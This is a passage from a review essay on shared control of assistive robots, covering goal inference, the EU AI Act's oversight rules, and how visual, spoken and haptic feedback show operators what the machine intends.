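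A flickering display still shows the operator that the software can't tell the two objects apart, which is a good reason to push more firmly toward one of them. If the flicker is distracting, the designer can make the display wait until the new goal is well ahead, say at 65 per cent, and accept a short delay. Changing goals can't account for most of the scarcity of explanations, because Hagenow and colleagues list only 22 of their 195 papers under intent or goal inference. Some of the 32 papers on blending may also infer a goal, but a system that filters a tremor or brakes before a wall doesn't need to guess one.

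### Habits of design

Time and attention limit what a system can convey during an action, but they don't explain why so many systems convey nothing. Part of the reason seems to be that designers assume the motion explains itself, and sometimes it does. Cimolino and Graham describe dePENd, a sketching aid that moves the user's pen with a magnet. After the user draws two short lines, the magnet drags the pen from the second back to the first. They remark that the pen's movements immediately convey intent, which is plausible when the user has just asked for that line.

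There is also a theoretical argument for the assumption. Alonso and de la Puente argue that when people do almost everything themselves, they know how the work is going and face little uncertainty. This applies to a robot arm whose blending weight α is close to 0, but not to one at α = 0.5, and even less to one whose α keeps changing.

Practice may partly make up for what the robot's motion doesn't show. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) examined a robot whose operators and software could both change its level of autonomy. Over several interactions, the operators came to understand the system better and trust it more. Hagenow and colleagues likewise suspect that some problems seen in experiments, most of which last less than an hour, would fade over days or months of use.

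If so, explanations might matter mainly to beginners. But an operator's understanding can improve and still be wrong, as it was for Cimolino and colleagues' players, whose false beliefs were sustained by chance successes. The rise in trust is also hard to evaluate without knowing how much trust the robot deserved. Practice helps most with behaviour that recurs. An operator can learn from experience that the arm often swings wide near the edge of its reach, but experience helps less when the arm swings around an obstacle the operator cannot see, because each such swing is new.

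Researchers' evaluations give them little reason to question the assumption. The most common measure in Hagenow and colleagues' sample is the NASA task load index, a questionnaire about workload. Tracking error, effort, success rate and completion time are also common. These measures would show that a robot had brought the cup to the operator in twelve seconds with little effort on the operator's part, but not whether the operator knew why it had taken the long way round or could have predicted what it would do next time. Confusion might increase effort or completion time, but a stiff joystick would too, so these measures couldn't identify confusion as the cause.

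The choice of participants also matters. In 41 of the 195 papers, fewer than two people took part, which typically means there was no user study or only an informal one, such as a demonstration by the researchers. Someone who wrote the arbitration rule already knows why a robot arm swung away from a cup and doesn't need an explanation. Among the larger studies, the median number of participants was 10. A small sample is not always a weakness, since some of these studies recruited experts, such as surgeons, who are hard to find. But ten people performing a task for less than an hour may never encounter the rare case in which the machine does something they can't understand.

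Mobility aids are the clearest example. Cimolino and Graham report that many evaluations of these devices included no disabled users, and the examples they cite account for six of the nine mobility systems in their survey. They found that the researchers typically concentrated on the technical problem of avoiding collisions. A tester who can handle a joystick precisely may make few mistakes for the software to correct, and so see few corrections that need explaining. The intended user will see many more, sometimes while crossing a crowded room. None of the nine devices signals its command to the person sitting in it. The lack of disabled testers may be part of the reason, although the survey can't establish that.

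People's preferences suggest that task success doesn't capture everything they care about. Matsumoto and Riek cite studies in which participants didn't prefer the more autonomous mode even when they acknowledged that it performed better, or when it was safer or took less time or effort. In other studies participants did prefer it, and two experiments on robot-assisted feeding had conflicting results. An explanation might not have changed anyone's mind, since people can understand a robot and still want to do the job themselves. But a designer who looks only at success rates won't find out whether people needed an explanation or just wanted to do the job themselves.

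Some designers leave explanations out deliberately because they want the help to go unnoticed. Cimolino and Graham call the typical design in their remote-robot group a "daemon assistant", after programs that run in the background of a computer. One smart wheelchair in their survey, which Ezeh and colleagues tested, uses a model of its user to choose the command the user is likely to find most agreeable, provided it also avoids obstacles and keeps the ride smooth. If the choice is good, the user has no reason to ask for an explanation. Unnoticed help may also protect the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's own actions.

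This aim is legitimate when the help is always of the same kind. Micron removes tremor for the same reason every time, and a surgeon can learn that reason once, in training. The aim is harder to defend when the machine's goal can differ from the operator's. Matsumoto and Riek consider a person who prefers a less safe way of doing a task. The robot could override the preference, comply with it, point out the trade-off, or try the safer way without discussing it and give in if the person insists. The last option may work smoothly, but a person who doesn't notice the robot's attempt can't weigh the reason for it. Matsumoto and Riek regard overriding the person as itself an ethical problem, and suggest that the robot should at least make clear what is happening.

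When a machine's unnoticed help goes wrong, the operator may not know that the machine contributed to the problem. A wheelchair user whose chair keeps drifting left might suspect the joystick, the floor or their own hand.

Cimolino and Graham propose a remote arm that would guide its operator's hand and so help the operator understand the assistance. They describe their proposals as largely speculative, but the idea doesn't depend on a faster computer or a more attentive operator. Much of the missing information already exists inside the machine, since a system that infers goals must compute a belief about them, and a system that blends commands must have a value for α. Showing this information to the operator requires a display and someone's decision to provide one.

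### Learned policies

When a neural network produces the machine's command, the reason may not exist inside the machine in any form that a display could show. A conventional controller might compare the elbow's angle with a stored limit and turn back when the two come close, so the programmer can attach a message to that comparison. A network trained on demonstrations turns camera images into movements using millions or billions of numbers, none of which is labeled "elbow joint". It may turn the arm back for the same reason, but nothing in the program records that reason.

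Some of these methods also eliminate the separate machine command that an explanation would be about. Hagenow and colleagues describe a method called Diffusion for Shared Autonomy, in which a network treats the operator's command as a noisy version of a good action and removes the noise. The network outputs a single corrected action without first producing a command of its own, so the operator has no earlier machine command to ask about.

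Even a network's uncertainty is hard to extract. Hagenow and colleagues call this a key challenge for the newer models and list several early attempts, such as measuring the spread of the network's possible actions or its uncertainty about each piece of its output. A robot could use such a measure to decide when to ask for help. But telling the operator that it is unsure would not give a reason, and the operator would also need to know whether the doubt concerned the object, the grasp or the whole task.

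Most of the surveyed systems don't use learned policies, so such policies can't be why explanations were scarce to begin with. Most of the 55 systems in Cimolino and Graham's survey rely on older methods, such as path planners, filters and force feedback. In Hagenow and colleagues' sample, optimisation is the largest category, with 41 papers. Reinforcement learning, imitation learning, generative models, deep learning and language models together have 49 entries, and since a paper could fall into more than one category, they cover at most about a quarter of the sample. Some older methods, such as a plain weighted average, also produce no reasons that could be reported to the operator.

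The problem is growing, however. The number of papers that used reinforcement learning rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2024, when the first three based on large language models also appeared. So far, people mainly use language in these systems to instruct or correct the robot. Hagenow and colleagues would like robots to use it too, to describe their uncertainty, reasoning or safety status. They also suggest building calibrated confidence estimates and requests for help into future models from the start, and letting a model show the person short predicted videos of how it might proceed. Such a video would show what the machine will do next, but not why. A fluent sentence from a language model would explain why only if it described what had actually produced the movement.

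### What European law requires

Designers are under little legal pressure to provide explanations, even from the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the most obvious place to look for such a duty. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024), a research roadmap, summarises the Act's idea of transparency as including "appropriate traceability and explainability". That phrase comes from a passage in the preamble about non-binding ethical principles, and the Act's binding articles are more limited.

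Article 14 covers human oversight of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person responsible for oversight must be able to do the following:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
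- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system with a button or a similar procedure

Article 13 also requires the system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to come with instructions. Neither article requires a machine to give a reason for an action while carrying it out. A robot arm with a clear manual, a status light and a stop button might well comply.

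The duty could arguably be read more strictly where control is shared. An operator who sees only the blended motion can hardly interpret the machine's output correctly, so this reading would require at least a display of the machine's command or of α. Such a display would make the system more transparent but still not explain its actions. No court has ruled on this reading, because the duty does not apply yet.

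The EU has postponed it through an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. The National Law Review gives medical devices and machinery as examples of such products, so the later date applies to a surgical robot.

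Even then, many shared-control systems will remain outside Article 14. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product must pass an assessment by an outside body, so a smart wheelchair that its manufacturer may certify alone would not qualify. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which are on a separate list of products, but the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

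The rights to an explanation in EU law don't fit shared control by joystick. Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, such as a refusal of credit, and the organisation that made the decision provides it afterwards. Alonso and de la Puente expected the General Data Protection Regulation to create a right to explanations, but its rules on automated decisions concern those made without human involvement, and in shared control the operator has a hand on the joystick the whole time.

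## Showing the inferred goal and the planned path

Operators often find out that the software has inferred the wrong goal only when the arm starts to resist them. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), twelve people compared several kinds of assistance with a robot arm, and users complained that one system, CASPER, "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal." *Robot Trajectron V3* (2026) describes a user who wanted to grasp a pill bottle from the right when the software had inferred a grasp from above. For nearly twelve seconds, the software dragged the arm back as the user tried to move away and turn the hand. The user then kept turning the hand for another eleven seconds to stop the arm from slipping back. The software had to choose the grasp from above before it could steer toward it, so a display could have shown that choice as soon as the arm began to resist.

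### How commands become a probability

Brooks and Szafir's system infers the operator's goal by treating it as a hidden state, which affects the operator's commands but cannot be observed by the software. Each way of grasping each object is a separate state, and an object's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its grasps. If the software assigns a probability of 30 per cent to holding the cup by the handle and 25 per cent to holding it by the rim, the cup's probability is 55 per cent, although neither grasp has reached 50.

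After each command, the software works out how well the command fits each grasp. It starts with the distance that the command would save:

$$R_x(s,u) = \text{dist}(s,x) - \text{dist}(s',x)$$

Here s is the current position of the robot's hand, s′ is its position after the command u, and x is the grasp. The software then turns this saving into a likelihood, the probability that an operator who wanted grasp x would give command u:

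$$p(u \mid x) = \frac{e^{R_x(s,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{R_x(s,u')}}$$

The sum in the denominator covers every command the operator could have given. Commands that bring the hand closer to the grasp are more likely, but a push in the wrong direction still has some probability, so one slip of the thumb doesn't rule an object out.

The last step is Bayes' rule. The software multiplies its previous belief in each goal g by the likelihood of the command and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

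$$b_{\text{new}}(g) = \frac{p(u \mid g)\, b(g)}{\sum_{g'} p(u \mid g')\, b(g')}$$

The full version also allows for an operator who changes their mind. In their experiment, Brooks and Szafir set the chance of switching to another grasp of the same object at 1 per cent per step, and the chance of switching to another object at zero, which was reasonable because they told participants which object to pick up. With the same settings in a kitchen, someone who changed their mind halfway would have to outweigh all the evidence from their earlier pushes.

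When an object passes the 50 per cent threshold for assistance, a virtual sphere can appear around it to show the operator which object the software has inferred as the goal.

### A detour that looks like a change of goal

In a simple example, the operator can reach for a cup or a bottle, each with one possible grasp. The software starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. The operator wants the cup and pushes roughly toward it. That command has a likelihood of 0.6 if the goal is the cup and 0.3 if it is the bottle. The software multiplies each belief by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for the cup and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the bottle. It then divides both by their total, 0.45, to get new beliefs of 0.67 and 0.33, so the sphere appears around the cup.

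A bowl stands in the way, and the operator steers around it on the bottle's side. This sideways command has a likelihood of 0.2 if the goal is the cup and 0.6 if it is the bottle.

| Command | Likelihood if cup | Likelihood if bottle | Belief in cup | Belief in bottle | Sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| Push toward the cup | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | cup |
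| Detour around the bowl | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | bottle |

The software has mistaken the detour for a change of direction and now helps move the arm toward the bottle. The sphere moves to the bottle immediately, but the arm's motion may look right for several seconds. Suppose the two objects are 8 centimetres apart and the hand is 60 centimetres away, moving at 5 centimetres a second. Even if the arm goes straight for the bottle, after four seconds it is less than 3 centimetres from where it would be if it were heading for the cup. The error is even harder to see during the detour, because the operator expects the arm to move sideways.

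The sooner the operator notices the error, the fewer pushes they need to correct it. If they respond to the sphere by pushing toward the cup again, as clearly as the first time, the cup's probability returns to 57 per cent. If they make one more sideways movement before they notice, the bottle's probability reaches 82 per cent, and it takes three equally clear pushes toward the cup to bring the cup back above 50. On a real arm, each command usually gives much less evidence than in this example, but the evidence multiplies in the same way.

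The sphere looks the same whether the software is 51 or 99 per cent confident of the goal, and it doesn't show which grasp the software expects. In the struggle over the pill bottle, the operator and the software agreed about the object and disagreed only about how to approach it. A sphere would have surrounded the right bottle the whole time, so the operator would have needed to see the planned path to understand the disagreement.

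### Legible motion and predictable motion

Showing the goal and showing the path correspond to what roboticists call legibility and predictability. Motion is legible if someone watching it can quickly tell where the robot is going. It is predictable if someone who already knows the goal sees the motion they expected. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating Human Observer Inferences into Robot Motion Planning*, describe legibility as an inference from the motion to the goal and predictability as an inference from the goal to the motion.

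*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) confirmed in experiments that making a robot's goal easy to recognise can conflict with moving the way people expect. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a cup that stands just to the left of a bottle. Most people would expect a straight path to the cup, but for most of the way that path could equally well lead to the bottle. A path that first swings out to the left makes the cup the obvious target, but a person who already knows that the arm is going to the cup may wonder why it doesn't go straight there. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that moderate exaggeration made the goal easier to recognise, but beyond a certain point people found the motion confusing and became less confident about what the robot intended.

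A robot that shares control has an extra reason to be legible, because the goal it pursues is its guess about the operator's. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, already listed legibility among the challenges for such robots. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, have since built an arm whose assistance is itself the signal. At each step, the software picks the movement a with the highest value of λL + Q. The term Q is higher the closer the movement brings the hand to the inferred goal, and L measures legibility:

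$$L(a) = \log \pi(a \mid \theta^*) - \max_{\theta \neq \theta^*} \log \pi(a \mid \theta)$$

Here θ* is the inferred goal and π(a | θ) is the probability that an operator with goal θ would make movement a. L is high when the movement fits the inferred goal much better than any other goal. With λ = 0 the formula gives ordinary assistance, and a larger λ gives more exaggerated motion.

Twenty people tried three values of λ in a simulation with two targets whose directions differed by only about two degrees at the start. Halfway through each trial, the system paused and participants said which target they thought the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, they were right in 54 per cent of trials, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With legible motion, they were right in 96 per cent at the medium value of λ and 99 per cent at the high value.

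These figures suggest that operators can learn very little from ordinary assistive motion when objects are close together. They don't show that people would recognise a wrong guess from legible motion, because participants could score well by naming their own target whenever the software had inferred it correctly. Liu and colleagues note that they did not test cases in which the software was confident but wrong, and that legible, forceful assistance toward the wrong object might be harder to ignore.

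Legible motion also takes longer. When 15 people used a real robot arm to reach one of two small boxes, a trial took 11.1 seconds with legible assistance and 9.9 without it. Average joystick input fell by 27 per cent, but because trials were longer, total input per trial fell by only about 18 per cent. In the simulation, some participants found the high setting too assertive, and the average rating for collaboration with the robot was no better than at the medium setting.

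With a display, the arm can take the path the operator expects while a picture shows the goal, but the operator has to look at the picture.

### Adding the path to the goal

Brooks and Szafir tested whether such pictures make people more willing to let the arm work. All 27 participants wore a HoloLens, a Microsoft headset that overlays images on the wearer's view of the room. One group saw nothing about the assistance, another saw the sphere around the inferred goal, and a third saw the sphere and virtual copies of the robot's hand at points along the planned path. Everyone picked up the same four objects at each of the three blending weights, α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99.

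The main measure was the hands-off share, the percentage of each successful grasp during which the participant gave no command. Participants also rated the robot's predictability on a five-point scale and completed a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100.

| Average result | No display | Goal only | Goal and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off share | 33% | 39% | 58% |
| Predictability | 2.22 | 2.26 | 3.15 |
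| Usability | 63 | 65 | 77 |

Showing both the goal and the path significantly increased the hands-off share and the predictability rating. Showing only the goal had no significant effect on either. The differences in usability were not significant, although the 14-point difference between the first and last groups would be useful if it were real.

The path may have mattered because only it showed the arm's detours around joint limits in advance. But the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two displays, since no group saw the path alone, and a path that ends at the cup also shows that the cup is the goal.

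At the lower blending weights, the arm moves slowly once the operator has let go, so each decision to let go takes up more of the trial. The difference between hands-off shares of 33 and 58 per cent may therefore overstate how much more often people let go, and letting go is not always wise.

A path is easier to display for a mobile robot because its operator often steers by a map. In *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025), operators searched for targets with a small wheeled robot. Their screen showed the robot's camera picture beside a map with its intended route. The study compared control methods, not displays, so it did not measure how much showing the route helped.

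### Seeing or hearing the guess

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, studied how much of the software's belief to show and whether to show it or speak it. Earlier studies had each tested a particular display with a particular controller. Belsare and colleagues kept the controller the same and changed only the feedback, in four versions:

- **Sparse visual:** a box around the inferred object in a camera picture on a tablet
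- **Rich visual:** boxes around all the objects, with names and confidence scores, coloured from red for low confidence to green for high
- **Sparse spoken:** the name of the new object whenever the guess changed
- **Rich spoken:** the name and confidence score of every object above 40 per cent

The 25 participants used all four, as well as silent assistance and an unaided joystick. One task was to put bottles and condiments on two shelves. The other was to pick three items out of a cluttered group of six and sort them into recycling bins.

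The assistance came from an earlier system by the same group, which Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, describe. It does not build up a probability from past commands. Instead, it gives every object a confidence score at each moment:

$$c = 0.3 \times \text{agreement} + 0.7 \times e^{-d}$$

Agreement is highest when the operator pushes straight toward the object and negative when they push away. The distance from the robot's hand to the object is d. The machine's share of control rises with the highest score, up to 0.8. Because the score depends so much on distance, moving the hand past the wrong object can shift the guess toward that object. The score is not a measured success rate, so a participant who read "60 per cent" could not assume the software would be right six times out of ten.

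In both tasks, all four kinds of feedback increased the proportion of time that the inferred goal matched the object the task called for, and reduced the number of times the inferred goal switched during a trial. The four kinds did not differ significantly, so showing the full set of confidence scores had no measurable benefit over showing the name or outline of a single object.

Belsare and colleagues interpret the switches as corrective inputs, but they counted changes in the software's guess, not pushes on the joystick. The controller was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from the participants, whose steering presumably became easier to interpret once they could see or hear the guess. That is a benefit, but it doesn't necessarily mean the participants did less work.

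Trust improved less consistently. On a seven-point scale, sparse visual feedback raised it from 4.56 to 5.52 in the sorting task. No other version produced a significant rise in sorting, and none did in shelving. At the end of each task, participants chose their favourite:

| Preferred version | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Rich visual | 52% | 16% |
| Sparse visual | 24% | 48% |
| Sparse spoken | 12% | 16% |
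| Rich spoken | 0% | 8% |
| Silent assistance | 8% | 4% |
| Unaided joystick | 4% | 8% |

Clutter seems to explain the reversal between the tasks. One participant liked the confidence numbers while shelving but "did not even look at the labels or the numbers" while sorting. Some people preferred short spoken cues because they could keep their eyes on the objects. Rich speech was much less popular, and one participant found it "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". A typical message gave the confidence in two objects in about 20 words, which takes eight seconds to say at an ordinary pace, and the AI's guess might have changed by the time it finished.

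### Why showing only the goal helped in one study

Belsare and colleagues found that showing the inferred goal was enough, while Brooks and Szafir found no significant benefit from showing it. The two experiments differed in almost every way that might matter.

| | Brooks and Szafir | Belsare and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27, each with one display | 25, each with every display |
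| Visual goal display | Sphere in a headset | Box on a tablet |
| Inference | Accumulates evidence from past commands | Uses the current push and distance |
| Machine's share | Fixed within each round | Rises with confidence |
| Main measures | Hands-off share, predictability | Correct goal inferred, goal switches |

Much of the disagreement is probably due to the experiments measuring different things. An operator who can see that the software has picked the wrong object can correct it, whether or not they know how the arm will get there. To let go of the joystick, they also need some confidence in the path. So a goal display might well improve the software's inference without getting the operator to let go. Brooks and Szafir didn't report how often their software had the right goal, and Belsare and colleagues didn't show anyone a path, so neither experiment can confirm this.

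The systems also differed in how they guessed the goal. A display can make a guess much steadier if that guess responds to every push and every nearby object. Brooks and Szafir's software combined evidence over time and assumed that the goal never changed, so its guess may have been steadier even without a display.

Finally, Brooks and Szafir could easily have missed a moderate effect. They compared different people, and the hands-off share varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of nearly 20 percentage points. The six-point increase with the goal display might be chance, or a real effect that three groups of this size were too small to reveal. Belsare and colleagues compared each participant with themselves, which removes much of that variation.

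### Cues for an operator who is looking elsewhere

Participants in both experiments had only one task and could look at the display whenever they liked. In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) had ten people track a moving target with a mouse while teaching a robot arm where to put a cup or which way to go around an obstacle. The target was on a screen at right angles to the robot, so participants could not watch both at once.

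The headset display showed every goal that the software considered likely. The path to each candidate goal was invisible when the software's belief in that goal was near 0, and turned from grey to bright orange as the belief rose toward 1. An operator could therefore see, without reading any numbers, when the software considered two shelves about equally likely to be the goal.

Mullen and colleagues built a wristband that squeezed and vibrated to signal operators while they were looking at the game. It vibrated at the top and bottom when the software needed the operator to choose between up and down, and at the sides when the choice was between left and right. Unlike a joystick that pushes back, it applied no force to the operator's controls.

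The software sent a prompt when the following quantity passed a threshold:

$$C(s) = \sum_g b(g)\,\big[Q_g(s,a_g) - Q_g(s,a_r)\big]$$

For each goal g, a_g is the best movement toward that goal, a_r is the movement the machine currently plans, and Q_g measures how good a movement is for reaching g. C is therefore the expected loss from carrying on without asking. Suppose two shelves are 40 centimetres apart, the software considers each equally likely to be the goal, and the arm moves 10 centimetres at a time toward the point midway between them. If Q is minus the square of the distance to the goal, in metres, remaining after the movement, C is about 0.004 when the arm is a metre from the midpoint and about 0.025 when it is 10 centimetres from it. The software is equally unsure in both places, but its uncertainty matters little until the arm is near the shelves.

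Mullen and colleagues expected the headset display to reduce the time participants spent steering, because they could see when the arm had inferred their goal. It did so in only one of the four tasks, and overall it was no better than a display on the game's screen or the wristband alone. The headset and wristband together reduced steering time compared with each of the other versions, and the software's confidence in the right goal was higher per second of steering. Participants scored higher in the game whenever they had the wristband.

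The experiment had no condition without feedback, so it compares ways of showing the belief but doesn't measure how much any of them adds. Several participants also found the headset uncomfortable, which may have worsened the results for the pictures. Since the on-screen display did about as well as the headset, Mullen and colleagues suggest that an ordinary screen with the wristband might work just as well.

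A much simpler cue can be enough when the operator mainly needs to know when to act. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), 28 pilots landed a drone on one of nine platforms with a silent assistant. The assistance worked very well, but some pilots were unsure what the assistant was trying to do and what it expected of them. Backman, Kulić and Chung (2023), in *From Novice to Skilled*, therefore put red and green lights on the drone. They also added a second task, photographing a platform from above.

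The assistant, a neural network, learned to use the lights by practising with simulated pilots, with no fixed rules programmed in. Some of these pilots took the photograph or started to descend when the light was green, and pushed the stick less when it was red, which gave the assistant more control. The network earned rewards for completing tasks, so it learned to use the lights to influence the pilot, not to report its estimate of the goal.

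In the main experiment, 29 people flew with the assistant alone, with the assistant and its lights, and with a headset that showed the drone's height and heading. The researchers didn't explain the lights but encouraged the pilots to think about what they might mean. The success rate was about 96 per cent with or without the lights. The lights cut the time for a photograph by about a fifth and the distance flown by 18 per cent, but did not make landings significantly faster. Photographs were probably quicker because a green light meant pilots no longer had to guess whether the platform was in the frame.

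The pilots' agreement with "I understood what the assistant wanted me to do" also rose, from 2.45 to 3.38 on a scale from 0 to 4. They ranked the lights above both alternatives and reported less mental effort than with the assistant alone.

The lights had a drawback in one mission. The drone started close to the platform and already lined up with it, so the pilot's movements gave the assistant little evidence of their goal, and the green light came on late. Some pilots hovered above the platform waiting for it, although they would have tried to land if there had been no lights. They had learned that green meant "go", so they took its absence as a signal to wait, when the assistant simply had not yet inferred their goal.

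### Displays that change how the operator teaches the robot

An operator who can see the software's guess responds to it, and the software uses those responses as evidence for its next guess. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by displaying the software's belief in each goal as a percentage. In an online study, 25 people watched the start of a simulated arm's movement and decided whether to steer it or let it continue. They were more likely to let it continue when they could see the percentages. In the laboratory, ten people steering a real arm also gave fewer inputs when they had the display.

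Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people let go more readily when the software is right and step in more readily when it is wrong. The evidence for letting go is stronger, because the tests they report cover letting go and total input.

If a display changes what people do, software that ignores the display may misinterpret them. The usual method assumes that people want to make progress without much effort, and gives each command a cost for every possible goal θ:

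$$\text{cost} = \text{dist}(s + a,\theta) - \text{dist}(s,\theta) + \lVert a \rVert$$

The first two terms measure whether the push a moves the hand closer to the goal or further away, and the last is the size of the push. A push is stronger evidence for a goal when its cost for that goal is lower. Hoegerman and colleagues multiply the last term by the displayed belief b(θ), so a push of a given size adds more to the cost if the screen already shows that the software has inferred the goal.

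Suppose the screen shows a 90 per cent probability that the operator wants the cup and 10 per cent that they want the bottle, and the operator makes a push of size 1 that brings the hand equally close to both. Under the usual rule, this push is no evidence either way, so the probability of the cup stays at 90 per cent. The new rule penalises the effort by 0.9 if the operator wants the cup and by 0.1 if they want the bottle, because an operator who wanted the cup and saw the 90 per cent on the screen would probably have stopped pushing. Likelihood falls exponentially with the penalty, so with the formula's sensitivity set to 1, the push is e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as likely if the operator wants the bottle. The probability of the cup drops to 80 per cent.

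If the operator stops moving the joystick, the cost is zero for every goal and the system's belief about the goal stays the same. The system then raises the machine's share of control step by step while the operator leaves the joystick alone.

Twelve people tested the new rule against the usual one, with and without the display, on three kitchen tasks, such as fetching the salt and bringing a spoon to a plate. In all three tasks they needed significantly fewer inputs with the new rule, and they felt that the robot predicted their goals better and adapted faster. Some of this reduction in inputs may come from the new method's gradual increase in the machine's share of control rather than from its better interpretation of their pushes.

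The new rule also depends on the operator reading the screen. A person who is watching the cup, or who likes to steer, may keep pushing toward the right object after the software has identified it. The software would then treat this help as an objection and lower its confidence in the correct goal.

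## Conveying the machine's command through force

In haptic shared control, operators feel the machine's command through the same hand they use to give their own. For example, a driver who feels the steering wheel pull to the left knows immediately which way the lane-keeping system is steering, without looking away from the road.

*Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) adds the condition that the control's position must remain the direct input to the machine. In a car, for example, the front wheels follow the steering wheel whether the driver or the software turned it. The force can push the operator away from a boundary, as the glue gun does at the surface of a stored shape, or pull them toward a path the software has computed.

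### A spring on the steering wheel

The usual way to pull an operator toward a path is to imitate a spring:

$$\tau = k(\theta_m - \theta)$$

Here θ is the actual angle of the wheel, θ_m is the angle the machine has computed, k is the stiffness, and τ is the torque, or twist, that the motor applies to the wheel. On a wheel with a radius of 20 centimetres, a torque of one newton metre (Nm) feels like a half-litre bottle of water hanging from the side of the rim.

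Suppose the machine's angle is 10 degrees to the left while the driver wants to go straight. The driver's arms also behave somewhat like a spring, which pulls toward the driver's angle θ_h with a stiffness k_h. Friction and road forces aside, the wheel settles where the two torques cancel:

$$\theta = \frac{k}{k + k_h}\,\theta_m + \frac{k_h}{k + k_h}\,\theta_h$$

This is linear blending again, with α = k/(k + k_h). The table shows the result for three hypothetical motors and a driver whose arms have a stiffness of 0.2 Nm per degree.

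| Motor stiffness k (Nm per degree) | Machine's share α | Wheel settles at | Torque the driver feels | Torque needed to keep the wheel straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 2° | 0.4 Nm | 0.5 Nm |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 5° | 1.0 Nm | 2 Nm |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 8° | 1.6 Nm | 8 Nm |

With this law, a stiffer spring makes the machine's command easier for the driver to notice, but it also gives the machine more authority. Griffiths and Gillespie, whose 2005 experiment Abbink, Mulder and Boer review, described a similar trade-off, in which drivers struggle to overpower a stiff spring but a weak one does little to keep the car on course. None of the fixed-stiffness user studies in the review explained how the researchers had chosen their forces, and trial and error seems to have been the most common method. This approach often worked. For example, Griffiths and Gillespie's drivers followed their lane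 at least 30 per cent better with the assistance, which also reduced visual demand by about 29 per cent.

Unlike the user of an ordinary joystick, the driver can change α in the middle of a movement. If they tense their arms until k_h reaches 0.8, the motor in the middle row can turn the wheel only 2 degrees, and the machine's share falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Abbink, Mulder and Boer describe three responses to a guiding force: people can stay relaxed and ignore it, tense up and resist it, or actively give way and amplify it. Reflexes produce part of the response. The operator can override the machine as long as the designer limits its force to less than a person can exert.

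The spring also helps the driver infer what the machine commanded. An operator who sees only the motion can't tell, but a driver who also feels the torque can, because θ_m = θ + τ/k. If the wheel is at 5 degrees, the torque is 1 Nm and k is 0.2 Nm per degree, the machine's angle must be 10 degrees. A driver who is used to the spring may have a feel for this angle without calculating it. This inference works only while k stays the same. If k were 0.05, the same torque at the same wheel angle would mean that the machine's angle was 25 degrees.

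Some force feedback is much harder to interpret. In the haptic flight director, a design for aircraft, the autopilot's full command takes effect when the stick is centred. The pilot feels that command as a disturbance, resists it to keep the stick centred, and moves the stick off centre to add their own command. Abbink, Mulder and Boer expect pilots to struggle to understand when and how to disagree with such a system, because the stick's position no longer shows what command the aircraft is receiving.

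### A weak push as a sign of doubt

Since stiffness determines how strong the signal is, a designer might vary it to tell the operator how certain the machine is. Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, did this for a robot arm that puts a peg into a hole, a stand-in for drilling in aircraft factories. The operator holds a motorised handle at a separate workstation. A virtual spring pulls the handle toward the machine's planned position with the stiffness

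$$k = k_{min} + \alpha\,(k_{max} - k_{min})$$

The spring's stiffness ranges from 10 to 75 newtons per metre. The machine's share of control, α, falls as its estimated chance of failure rises, so this estimate determines both how control is shared and how stiff the spring is. If the operator's hand is 20 millimetres from the machine's position, the spring pulls with 1.5 newtons when α is 1, 0.85 newtons when it is 0.5, and 0.2 newtons when it is 0.

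The researchers compared this arrangement with the same robot working alone, moving the hole up to 30 millimetres sideways from the position assumed in the software. Alone, the robot failed more than half the time once the error exceeded 6 millimetres. With an operator, it succeeded in all 70 runs but took an average of 5.8 seconds instead of 4.5.

All 70 runs came from one person who already knew the system, and no run used a spring of constant stiffness. The comparison therefore shows that a practised person with a camera can correct a robot that is aiming at the wrong spot, but not that the person learned anything from the weakening spring. In a typical run that Owan and colleagues describe, the operator followed the machine's path until about 4.2 seconds in, then saw on the camera that it was wrong and had the peg in the hole by 5.4 seconds. The weak spring made the path easier to correct.

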